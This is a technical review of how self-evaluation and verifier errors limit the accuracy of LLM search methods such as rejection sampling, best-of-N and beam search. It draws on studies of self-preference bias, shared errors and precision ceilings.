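If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions an evaluator accepts are correct, the verifier gain is 15 percentage points. This is the improvement from sampling until the evaluator accepts a solution, with no limit on attempts. In a test of 144 solver-evaluator pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, the verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

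Self-evaluation gave the smallest gains and cross-family evaluation the largest. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they gained no more than weaker solvers from judging their own solutions. They were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or models in their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. The strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-evaluation, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something.

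Comparing the Qwen models before and after post-training gave a similar result. Post-training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 by 8.2% and that of Qwen3 by 35.4%, but it also made both more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, and they gained less from evaluating their own work. Both became more useful for judging solutions from other model families. Lu and colleagues therefore advise against using a strong reasoning model to evaluate its own solutions.

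They suggest that such models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, the remaining ones are mostly those it can't, so it will miss them on a second look too. This is plausible, but counting phrases in four model families cannot show that the earlier checking caused the low gains.

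Part of the result may also arise because strong solvers have little room to improve. A model that solves 95% of problems can gain at most five points from any evaluator. The cross-family averages include many weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and whose mistakes are probably easier to spot. False-positive rates aren't limited in this way, but a strong model's remaining errors tend to come from hard problems, where any judge might struggle.

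Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 post-trained models into vectors and measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. The more similar the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong ones, both within and across model families. Across families, greater similarity also went with lower verifier gain. They found associations in the same direction when they instead used the probability the evaluator assigned to the solver's text, after subtracting each solver's average to remove differences in how predictable the solvers' texts are in general. Neither measure shows whether two models make the same mistakes or merely write alike.

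### Mistakes that several models accept

Jin and colleagues measured how much models favour their own errors, separately from how lenient they are in general. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, under the same prompt and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. All six models still favoured their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At the lower figure, a model that accepted another model's error 60% of the time would accept a comparable error of its own 78% of the time. At the higher figure, it would do so 93% of the time.

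The models then answered the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases the new answer contained the same error or a compatible one, so most of these mistakes did not depend on the proposed answer influencing the judge. This is close to direct evidence of shared error, but it concerns mistakes in interpreting images, and mistakes in a long chain of reasoning may be less repeatable.

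A different model can still accept the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the 11,015 wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. That share would have been only about 15% if all wrong answers had been equally convincing and the judges had erred independently.

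Iyengar also compared one call with a majority of nine, sending each call to a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, slightly more than a single call did, and the accuracy of the selected answers changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of solutions sampled. The judges' mistakes were evidently less alike on GPQA than on MATH-500. Judges may share mistakes because they repeat the generator's reasoning error or because they all become lenient on the same hard problems, and their verdicts don't show which.

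### Self-preference and its critics

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than equally good text by another model. It could produce the pattern Jin and colleagues found even without a shared mistake, if the model favored writing that resembled its own.

The evidence that models favor their own answers is strongest where they grade open-ended writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions. All eight placed their own answers closer to first than the other judges' rankings would predict, by an average of 1.22 positions. But the result depends on the measure. One GPT model ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors, yet on raw scores it had the most negative self-bias of any judge.

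A model may also rate its answers highly because they are good. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate three stronger models gave them. The difference was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model still favoured itself by 4.8 points. Rewriting the judge's and the competing model's answers in the same style reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so style accounts for part of it. The stronger models' verdicts are also imperfect and agreed with people on 74 of 100 comparisons.

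Neither method accounts for questions that may be too hard for the judge. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one has usually failed the question itself, so it may be unable to judge anyone's answer. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference they had measured exceeded this baseline.

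On MATH-500 the effect almost disappeared. Seven of the eleven models favoured their own wrong answers no more than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own by 20.0 points, but that figure comes from only 20 questions. More of the effect remained on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points.

Roytburg and colleagues also divide a judge's overall bias into two parts:

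bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L).

A is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, I is its average probability of choosing its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the same probability when it is better. The judge's overall bias is the share of comparisons in which it chooses its own answer, minus A. For example, if a small model has A = 0.5, I = 0.4 and L = 0.8, and a large one has 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, the overall bias is 10 percentage points for the small model and only 1.5 for the large one. The large model has less overall bias because it rarely gives the worse answer, but when it does, it is more likely than the small model to prefer its own. Overall bias can therefore fall while I rises, which may explain why Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models while Roytburg and colleagues often found more.

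Other designs also find little or no self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used a program to confirm that a proposed edit corrected a draft. Models rejected valid corrections to their own drafts 15.3% of the time, while other models rejected valid corrections to the same drafts 20.4% of the time. Using a program avoids relying on another model's opinion. However, the comparison models varied greatly in strictness, and with 85 drafts the test could have missed an effect of up to about 13 percentage points.

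Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, found that models preferred their own text by 1.9 points, with an upper bound of about four points. The difference could be chance. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, appear to favor model-written text in general. These texts had no right answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether models accept errors.

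In raw scores, some newer models favour their own work and others mark it down. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than that of others, and a Qwen3.6 model scored its own 0.90 points lower. According to Żatuchin, the apparent self-preference disappeared on three of four criteria once the analysis controlled for quality and the judges' severity, though merely labelling a text as the judge's own still changed its score. Preference for models from the same family may be more persistent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges that never scored their own output, and Żatuchin reports that they favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

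The critics have a good case that earlier work overstated self-preference, at least on problems with checkable answers, but that does not make self-evaluation reliable. If a judge accepts both its own wrong answer and another model's answer with the same mistake, the baseline of Roytburg and colleagues records no self-preference, even though the judge was wrong both times. Before they subtracted the baseline, the average probability that a model would choose its own wrong MATH-500 answer over a correct one ranged from 21% to 54%.

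### When all the chains are the model's own

In a search with self-evaluation, one model usually writes every candidate. Suppose the score of chain i is

sᵢ = qᵢ + b + eᵢ + rᵢ,

where qᵢ is the score the chain deserves, b is a fixed bonus for the model's own text, eᵢ is the extra credit from a shared error and rᵢ is random error. The bonus raises every score equally, so it cannot change which chain best-of-N returns. The shared error can, because only some chains contain the mistake that the model fails to see.

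The bonus does matter when the search compares a score with a fixed threshold. If b is 0.2, a wrong chain that should score 0.5 will score 0.7 and pass a threshold of 0.65. The bonus also matters if a second model contributes some of the chains, because the evaluator gives it to only some of them. In both cases the search accepts more wrong answers, which limits the accuracy it can reach no matter how many chains it samples.

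Self-preference may also vary from chain to chain. Żatuchin cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Among a model's own chains, this would favour the most typical ones, including those with a mistake the model typically makes. Such a preference acts like an error shared with the generator and can change which chain is chosen.

Hiding a chain's authorship from the model that judges it is unlikely to help much. When Qwen3-8B judged its answers to factual questions immediately after writing them, 30.8% of all its answers were both wrong and accepted. When it judged them in a separate conversation, with the reasoning visible, the figure was 30.9%. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself misleads the model. A new conversation removes the record that the model wrote the chain, but the model still has whatever gaps in its knowledge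 led to the mistake.

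## How scoring errors affect the choice among finished chains

If an evaluator accepts some wrong chains, the search can't exceed a certain accuracy however many chains it samples. That limit depends on how often the model solves the problem and how often the evaluator accepts correct and wrong chains. When the search returns the chain with the highest score, its accuracy over many samples depends on how reliable the very highest scores are. If those scores tend to go to wrong chains, sampling more makes the answers worse.

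### Picking at random among accepted chains

Suppose the evaluator accepts or rejects each finished chain, and the search returns one of the accepted chains at random. If the evaluator accepts none, the search returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derives the probability of success. Let p be the probability that a chain is correct, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The probability that a chain is both correct and accepted is

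a = t × p,

and the probability that the evaluator accepts it at all is

s = a + f × (1 − p).

The evaluator rejects all N chains with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Picking at random among the accepted chains is the same as shuffling all N and taking the first accepted one. Wherever that chain comes in the order, it is correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted chains that are correct. Multiplying the two gives

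success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. If p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.27 and s = 0.41, so the ceiling is 65.9%.

| Chains sampled | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 64.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% |

With 16 chains, the model has almost certainly written a correct one, but the search still returns a wrong answer about a third of the time. Going from eight chains to 16 adds less than one percentage point.

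With a single chain, the evaluator lowers accuracy. The model alone would be right 30% of the time, but the evaluator rejects a tenth of its correct chains, and there is no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering one attempt through a language-model evaluator lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no evaluator with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

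Accepting wrong chains and rejecting correct ones have different effects on success as N grows. Halving the false-positive rate f to 0.1 lifts the ceiling from 66% to 79%, while raising t to 1, so that the evaluator never rejects a correct chain, lifts it only to 68%. Sampling more chains can make up for a rejected correct chain, but it doesn't reveal that an accepted chain is wrong. At N = 1 the false-positive rate has no effect on success, so a test with few chains can make a lenient evaluator look good.

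Real self-evaluations can be much more lenient than the one in this example. In Tu, Ni and Bi's experiment, Qwen3-8B had t = 1 and f = 0.84 when it judged its own MATH-500 answers with its reasoning in view. On a problem with p = 0.3, those rates give a ceiling of 34%, so unlimited sampling would add less than four percentage points to the accuracy of a single chain. The ceiling would be 42% at the rates the model had when it judged the answer without the reasoning.

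### Why hard problems suffer most

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds at the ceiling = (t/f) × p/(1 − p).

The evaluator multiplies the model's own odds by t/f, which is 4.5 in the example. The last column of the table shows how low f would have to be for a ceiling of 90% if t stayed at 0.9.

| Solve rate p | Ceiling with f = 0.2 | f needed for a 90% ceiling |
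|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 94.7% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 65.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 19.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 4.3% | 0.1% |

On a hard problem, there are so many wrong chains that even a small share of them can outnumber the correct ones. If 5% of 1,000 chains are correct, the evaluator accepts 45 of the 50 correct chains and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. Coverage doesn't reflect these errors because it only measures whether any chain is correct, and 100 chains would almost certainly include a correct one. Repeated sampling is most attractive on problems the model rarely solves, but those problems also require the most accurate evaluator.

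The formula applies to one problem at a time, so putting averages into it can mislead. Suppose half of a set of problems have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.05. The average solve rate of 0.425 would give a ceiling of 77%, but the average of the two real ceilings is 57%. Averages can also mislead when estimating coverage. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

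This also affects verifier gain, because Lu and colleagues calculate it over a whole dataset. Most of the accepted correct chains come from easy problems, so precision over the dataset can be higher than the accuracy from resampling each problem until the evaluator accepts. Verifier gain is still useful for comparing evaluators, and its correlation with measured improvement grew considerably when they raised the limit on attempts from three to ten.

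Error rates also differ between problems. On GPQA, the judges' acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar ignored this variation and used one average for each rate, the formula predicted that using nine judge calls instead of one would add 10.0 points of accuracy with 64 chains, about twice the real gain. Uneven false-positive rates can, however, raise the average ceiling. If f is 0 on one problem and 0.4 on another, with p and t as in the first example, the ceilings are 100% and 49%. Their average is about 75%, compared with 66% when f is 0.2 on both problems.

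Hard problems also explain why coverage can keep rising long after accuracy has levelled off. With a fixed false-positive rate, success approaches its ceiling exponentially, so a few dozen chains are usually enough to get close to it. Coverage over a whole set of problems grows much more slowly, because the set always includes some that the model solves at most once in a thousand attempts. Each of these adds to coverage when a correct chain appears, but by then the evaluator has accepted many wrong chains for it.

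A majority vote has a different limit on its accuracy, which depends on whether the model's most common answer is correct (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026). A vote can therefore succeed when only 5% of chains are correct if the wrong answers are scattered, and fail when 40% are correct if half of the chains agree on the same wrong answer.

### Best-of-N and the ROC curve

Best-of-N compares scores and doesn't accept or reject individual chains. But any score can be used to accept or reject chains by setting a threshold, and each threshold has its own t and f. Both rates are near 0 when the threshold is very strict and rise toward 1 as it is loosened. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every threshold. The area under the curve, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen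 wrong one.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of best-of-N on a given problem depends only on p and this curve. Best-of-N fails when a wrong chain has the highest score. Take one of the N chains, which is wrong with probability 1 − p, and let F be the share of all wrong chains that would score higher than it. If scores are continuous, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let T(F) be the share of correct chains that would score higher. Each of the other chains scores lower with probability

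ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The wrong chain wins if all N − 1 others score lower. Any of the N chains could be that winner, so

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

A perfect evaluator has T(F) = 1 everywhere, and the formula then reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

As N grows, ψ(F)^(N−1) shrinks to almost nothing except where F is close to 0, so only the part of the curve next to the origin still matters. If m is the slope of the curve there, accuracy approaches

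m × p / (m × p + 1 − p).

This is the precision ceiling with t/f replaced by m. The slope is the frequency of the highest scores among correct chains divided by their frequency among wrong chains. If some correct chains outscore every wrong chain, the limit is 100%.

Evaluators with the same area under the curve can have different slopes here. For example, three evaluators might each score every chain either high or low, with best-of-N breaking ties at random. With each of them, a correct chain outscores a wrong one 80% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The accuracies are for p = 0.3.

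| Correct chains scored high | Wrong chains scored high | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 43% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | 43% | 55% | 63% | 63% |
| 60% | 0% | 43% | 61% | 96% | 100% |

The three evaluators give the same accuracy with two chains, p² + 2p(1 − p) × area, because they have the same area, but their accuracies differ widely with 16. As more chains are added, the evaluator that gives every correct chain a high score has the lowest limit on accuracy. The one that misses 40% of correct chains has the highest limit, because it never gives a wrong chain a high score.

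Results with a few chains are therefore a poor guide to results with many. Dorner and colleagues consider an evaluator whose accuracy levels off below 100% as the number of chains, N, grows. They prove that, over any finite range of N, other evaluators can match it as closely as one likes, even though at larger N the accuracy of one falls to zero and that of another rises to 100%. The fall to zero is impossible if the ROC curve is concave. Its slope then never increases from left to right, so a higher score never makes a chain less likely to be correct. Even then, you can't tell from results at small N alone whether accuracy will level off below 100% or rise to 100%.

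### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling generates chains one at a time and returns the first whose score clears a threshold. It needs 1/s chains on average, and its accuracy is a/s, the ceiling for that threshold. With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, it uses 2.4 chains on average and is right 66% of the time. With the same evaluator, best-of-N with three chains is right only 53% of the time, counting "accepted" as a high score and "rejected" as a low one.

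Rejection sampling does better because it stops as soon as a chain passes the threshold, which happens on the first attempt 41% of the time here, so it can generate more chains in the other cases. Best-of-N always generates all N chains. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of chains. The advantage disappears as the number of chains grows and the threshold becomes stricter, because the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit.

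Rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel, and its threshold gives only indirect control over the number of chains. An ordinary parallel search can still stop early once the evaluator accepts a chain. Iyengar simulated this stopping rule on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with the public tests as the evaluator. Stopping at the first accepted program solved about as many problems as generating a fixed number of programs, while using 5% to 25% less of the budget.

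Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with Qwen3 and Llama models. The evaluator reasoned about a solution and then scored it from 0 to 10, and most of the tests used the average of five scores. For each of a few GSM8K questions, they generated and scored 1,000 solutions, estimated the ROC curve from them, and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated runs of both methods. The predictions were very close. However, the simulations drew on the same 1,000 solutions as the estimates, so the match confirms the formulas but doesn't show that someone could forecast accuracy from a small sample.

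On one question, best-of-N results were almost identical across several evaluators for up to three chains, then diverged. On another, Llama-3.2-3B judged its own solutions, and Llama-4 judged them too for comparison. Rejection sampling beat best-of-N with both evaluators, even though Llama-3.2-3B's ROC curve wasn't fully concave.

In tests on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions, and the larger Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged them. Rejection sampling was at first more accurate than best-of-N for the same number of solutions, but best-of-N caught up as the number grew. On GSM8K, the two judges did equally well with few solutions but differed with more. The mathematics also applies when a model judges its own solutions instead of a smaller model's, but the ROC curve may have a different shape, because a model may give its highest scores to mistakes it can't recognise.

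### When noise only wastes effort

Some noise slows the search down without misleading it. Suppose chains differ in quality by degree, as written explanations do, and that each score is the chain's true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how far the top-scoring candidate's true quality exceeds the average:

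true gain = h² × σ × κ.

Choosing the highest-scoring of N chains raises expected quality above the average by h²σκ, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and h² = 1/2, then σ = √2 and the gain is 0.71κ. Without noise the gain would be κ, so selection keeps 71% of it at every N.

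Increasing the number of chains from four to 16 raises κ from about 1.03 to about 1.77, and so raises the noisy evaluator's gain from 0.73 to 1.25. A perfect evaluator would need only about six chains to reach 1.25, so the noise cancels the benefit of the other ten. Even with this noise, sampling more chains always increases the gain.

The winner's score still overstates how good the winner is. With 16 chains, the top score is on average 2.5 above the mean, twice the true gain. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate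 is on average 0.85 too high.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. It also cites experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made a profit but groups of six or seven lost money.

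Choosing the highest-scoring chain, as best-of-N does, is still the best option despite the optimizer's curse if the noise in the scores has the same distribution for every chain. But the winning chain's score will be too high, even if scores are accurate for chains in general. The harm comes from treating that score as accurate, for instance by reporting it to a user as the chance that the answer is right.

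Hu and Tang measured this overstatement in a related setting, where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that did best on a small set of test questions. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Their normal model also overstated the scores' reliability when the true effects included occasional extreme values, so 71% may be optimistic for real chains.

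### When more chains lower accuracy

When each chain is either right or wrong, the effect of scoring noise depends on which kind gets more of the very highest scores. If both kinds have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and correct chains score higher on average, almost all of the very highest scores belong to correct chains, and best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. If wrong chains' scores are more spread out, almost all of the very highest scores belong to wrong chains, even though their average is lower, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero.

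A few attractive mistakes are enough to cause this. Suppose 30% of a model's chains are correct and score 8 out of 10. Another 65% contain an obvious mistake and score 3. The last 5% contain a mistake that the model doesn't notice, perhaps because it is an error shared with the generator, and they look so convincing that they score 9. Best-of-N is right when the sample has at least one correct chain and none of the convincing wrong ones, so its accuracy is

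0.95^N − 0.65^N.

| Chains sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 48% | 64% | 66% | 63% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

Every chain after the sixth makes the result worse, even though this evaluator is excellent by the usual measure, scoring a correct chain above a wrong one 93% of the time. Picking at random among the chains that score at least 8 would be right at most 86% of the time, because correct chains outnumber convincing wrong ones six to one. Choosing the highest-scoring chain discards those correct chains.

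The ROC curve in this example isn't concave, because a chain scored 9 is less likely to be correct than one scored 8. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy can decline with N only when the curve isn't concave. *Decision System Engineering* describes the general pattern, in which the score of the selected output keeps rising while its true quality peaks and then falls.

Choosing among more chains can lower accuracy when the scores come from the generating model. When Kang and colleagues chose chains by average log-probability, accuracy was slightly lower with 64 chains than with eight.

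In Iyengar's experiments, the better selection method depended on the task. On MATH-500, choosing the solution with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak evaluators, gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for picking among solutions that a language-model judge had accepted. On GPQA, choosing by the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, while a single judge call per solution gave 46% to 49%. In the experiment with coding agents, choosing the attempt with the highest score beat every fixed threshold by at least 4.4 points with 16 attempts.

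The accuracy of best-of-N is hard to predict because it depends on rare, extreme scores. When Iyengar forecast the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring of 16 coding attempts, the estimate was 2.4 points too high. Replacing the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a normal distribution made the estimate 7.4 points too low. Predicting whether best-of-N will remain accurate with 100 chains requires labelled examples of the highest-scoring chains, and a small sample contains few of them.

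### An earlier result with unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* before Iyengar and Dorner and colleagues did. They used unit tests written by people as evaluators, rather than models judging their own work. They had models write programs for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of coding tasks, and accepted a program if it passed the original tests. They then checked whether it was actually correct using the much more thorough tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

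Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For several weak models, accepted programs were less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited sampling could not have raised these models to GPT-4o's accuracy. This contradicted the hope that a cheap model could match an expensive one by making more attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar uses it to mean the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and on HumanEval+ that share rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model can have a higher rate by Iyengar's definition and a lower one by Stroebl's because its mistakes are subtler but much rarer. If a weak model solves 10% of tasks and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, 88% of its accepted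 programs are correct. If a strong model solves 90% of tasks and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 97% of its accepted programs are correct.

They also considered cases where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it may be when a hidden bug reaches users. They gave each correct program a value of 1, a task with no accepted program a value of 0, and each accepted wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they examined, even though they did not penalize extra attempts. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

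A string of rejections is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. On each attempt, the model has an 87% chance of writing a correct program for 58% of tasks and a 13% chance for the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted at the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time, but one accepted after one rejection is correct 58% of the time, and one accepted after two is correct 42% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the search should stop after two attempts.

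The argument applies to any evaluator that sometimes accepts wrong answers, including a model that judges itself. Unlike the tests in this experiment, self-evaluation also rejects some correct chains. In the example, the search would then keep going on some easy tasks after finding a correct answer, so a rejection would be weaker evidence that a task is hard. The search would also sometimes discard a correct answer and then accept a wrong one.

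## How scoring errors build up when unfinished chains are pruned

When a search chooses among finished chains, a scoring error affects only that choice. When it prunes unfinished chains, dropping a step also drops every chain that could have followed from it, and the search usually goes through several rounds of pruning before it reaches an answer. The evaluator also has less evidence when it scores an unfinished chain. In the Game of 24, it can check a finished attempt by calculating one expression, but it may have to consider 108 sequences of moves to check whether three remaining numbers can still make 24.

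### Surviving several rounds

Suppose only one branch leads to the right answer, and it survives each round of pruning with the same probability, independently of the other rounds. Its chance of surviving every round is that probability raised to the power of the number of rounds.

| Chance of surviving one round | Three rounds | Six rounds | Twenty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 53% | 12% |
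| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 94% | 82% |

An evaluator that seems reliable at each step can therefore lose the correct answer about half the time over six steps. But this calculation leaves out several features of real searches, most of which make this loss less likely.

A search usually keeps several branches, so the right one can survive without scoring highest. Suppose the right branch has five rivals, each of which independently outscores it 10% of the time. It comes first in 59% of rounds and in the top two in 92%. Over six rounds, the right branch survives 4% of the time if the search keeps one branch per round and 60% of the time if it keeps two.

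A search may also have more than one good branch. If every round has two, each with a 0.9 chance of surviving, the search loses both only 1% of the time per round and still has a good branch after six rounds 94% of the time. These figures assume that the evaluator's errors on the two branches are independent. If the evaluator rejects both for the same reason, the second branch adds no protection.

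Errors can also be correlated between rounds. An evaluator might always prune the right branch on one problem in ten and never on the others. The right branch then survives all six rounds on 90% of problems, compared with 53% if errors were independent, but running the search again won't solve the rest. A simulation with an evaluator of known accuracy can test such cases.

Pruning less often also reduces the losses. In the simple model, going from six rounds of pruning to three would raise survival from 53% to 73%. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) describes tree search as often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting, and proposes branching only where it seems necessary. The paper reports that its results then depend strongly on how accurately the need to branch is judged.

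### When guided search falls behind repeated sampling

Experiments with trained evaluators show that pruning can hurt search results. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to generate the chains. Some searches used a value model, which estimates the chance that an unfinished chain will end in a correct answer, and others used a process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct.

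In every setting, guided search did better when it produced one finished chain and worse when it produced many. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, gives exact coverage figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, along with coverage results for a modified search.

| Method | 1 finished chain | 8 finished chains | 16 finished chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
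| Search with a value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search that allows for uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

Chains that survive a guided search often share their early steps, so if the model misjudges one of those steps, the error can spoil many chains at once. With repeated sampling, a bad first step spoils only the chain it appears in. Sixteen finished chains from a guided search therefore protect less against early errors than sixteen independent attempts.

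The table counts only finished chains, which favors guided search. The search generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so a finished chain required roughly eight times as much text. Repeated sampling could produce eight independent chains with about the same amount of text as one guided chain, and their coverage was 84.7% against 75.4%. However, repeated sampling would still need a way to pick the correct chain out of the eight. Guided search with one chain leaves nothing to pick from, so its 75.4% is also its accuracy.

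The reversal was worse on harder problems. MATH problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. For DeepSeekMath, the table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search with a value model and repeated sampling.

| Finished chains | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

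When the training data left out level 5 problems, the lead on them shrank to 1.2 points with one chain, and the deficit grew to 32.8 points with 32 chains. Process reward models did even worse with 32 chains, trailing by 43.8 points on level 4, though Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels were part of the cause.

One way to find out why searches failed is to complete each unfinished chain several times and call it valid if any completion reaches the right answer. Using four completions per chain for GSM8K and 16 for MATH, this test showed that in 77% to 89% of failed searches with a value model, at least one round had valid chains available but kept none of them. In the other failures, the generator had at some point produced no valid chain.

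These percentages probably overstate the share of failures caused by the evaluator. A chain with only a 5% chance of success on each completion has a 56% chance of counting as valid after 16 completions, so some of the "valid" chains the search pruned were unlikely to succeed anyway. The percentages still show that the generator had often written something usable before the search went wrong.

### Relying less on the ranking

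Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the surviving chains partly at random. They turned the scores into probabilities and drew eight of 64 candidates. A temperature setting controlled how much the scores affected the draw. At the highest temperature, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. This nearly random choice kept a valid chain more often than taking the eight highest-scoring candidates. The difference was 6.1 percentage points on MATH, and 11.2 on level 5 problems when the training data excluded that level.

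The result is less damning than it sounds, because the test counted a round as a success if at least one of the eight chains was valid. Eight random chains may be more varied than the top eight, and so more likely to include a valid one, even if they are worse on average. The test also covered only individual rounds, not whole searches using the new rule.

In another test, they finished each candidate chain once and had the same value model score the result. Choosing by that score alone kept a valid chain 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points more often than choosing by the score of the unfinished chain. This fits the idea that finished chains are easier to judge. But a single completion also adds randomness, which helped by itself, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

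The uncertainty-aware search in the first table adds randomness where the evaluator's scores are least certain. Its value model produces a range of plausible scores for each chain, and the range is wider for chains unlike those in its training data. To fill each place in the beam, the search draws a set of scores, one per candidate, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. If it has already kept that candidate, it draws again. A candidate's chance of selection therefore depends on how likely it is to be the best.

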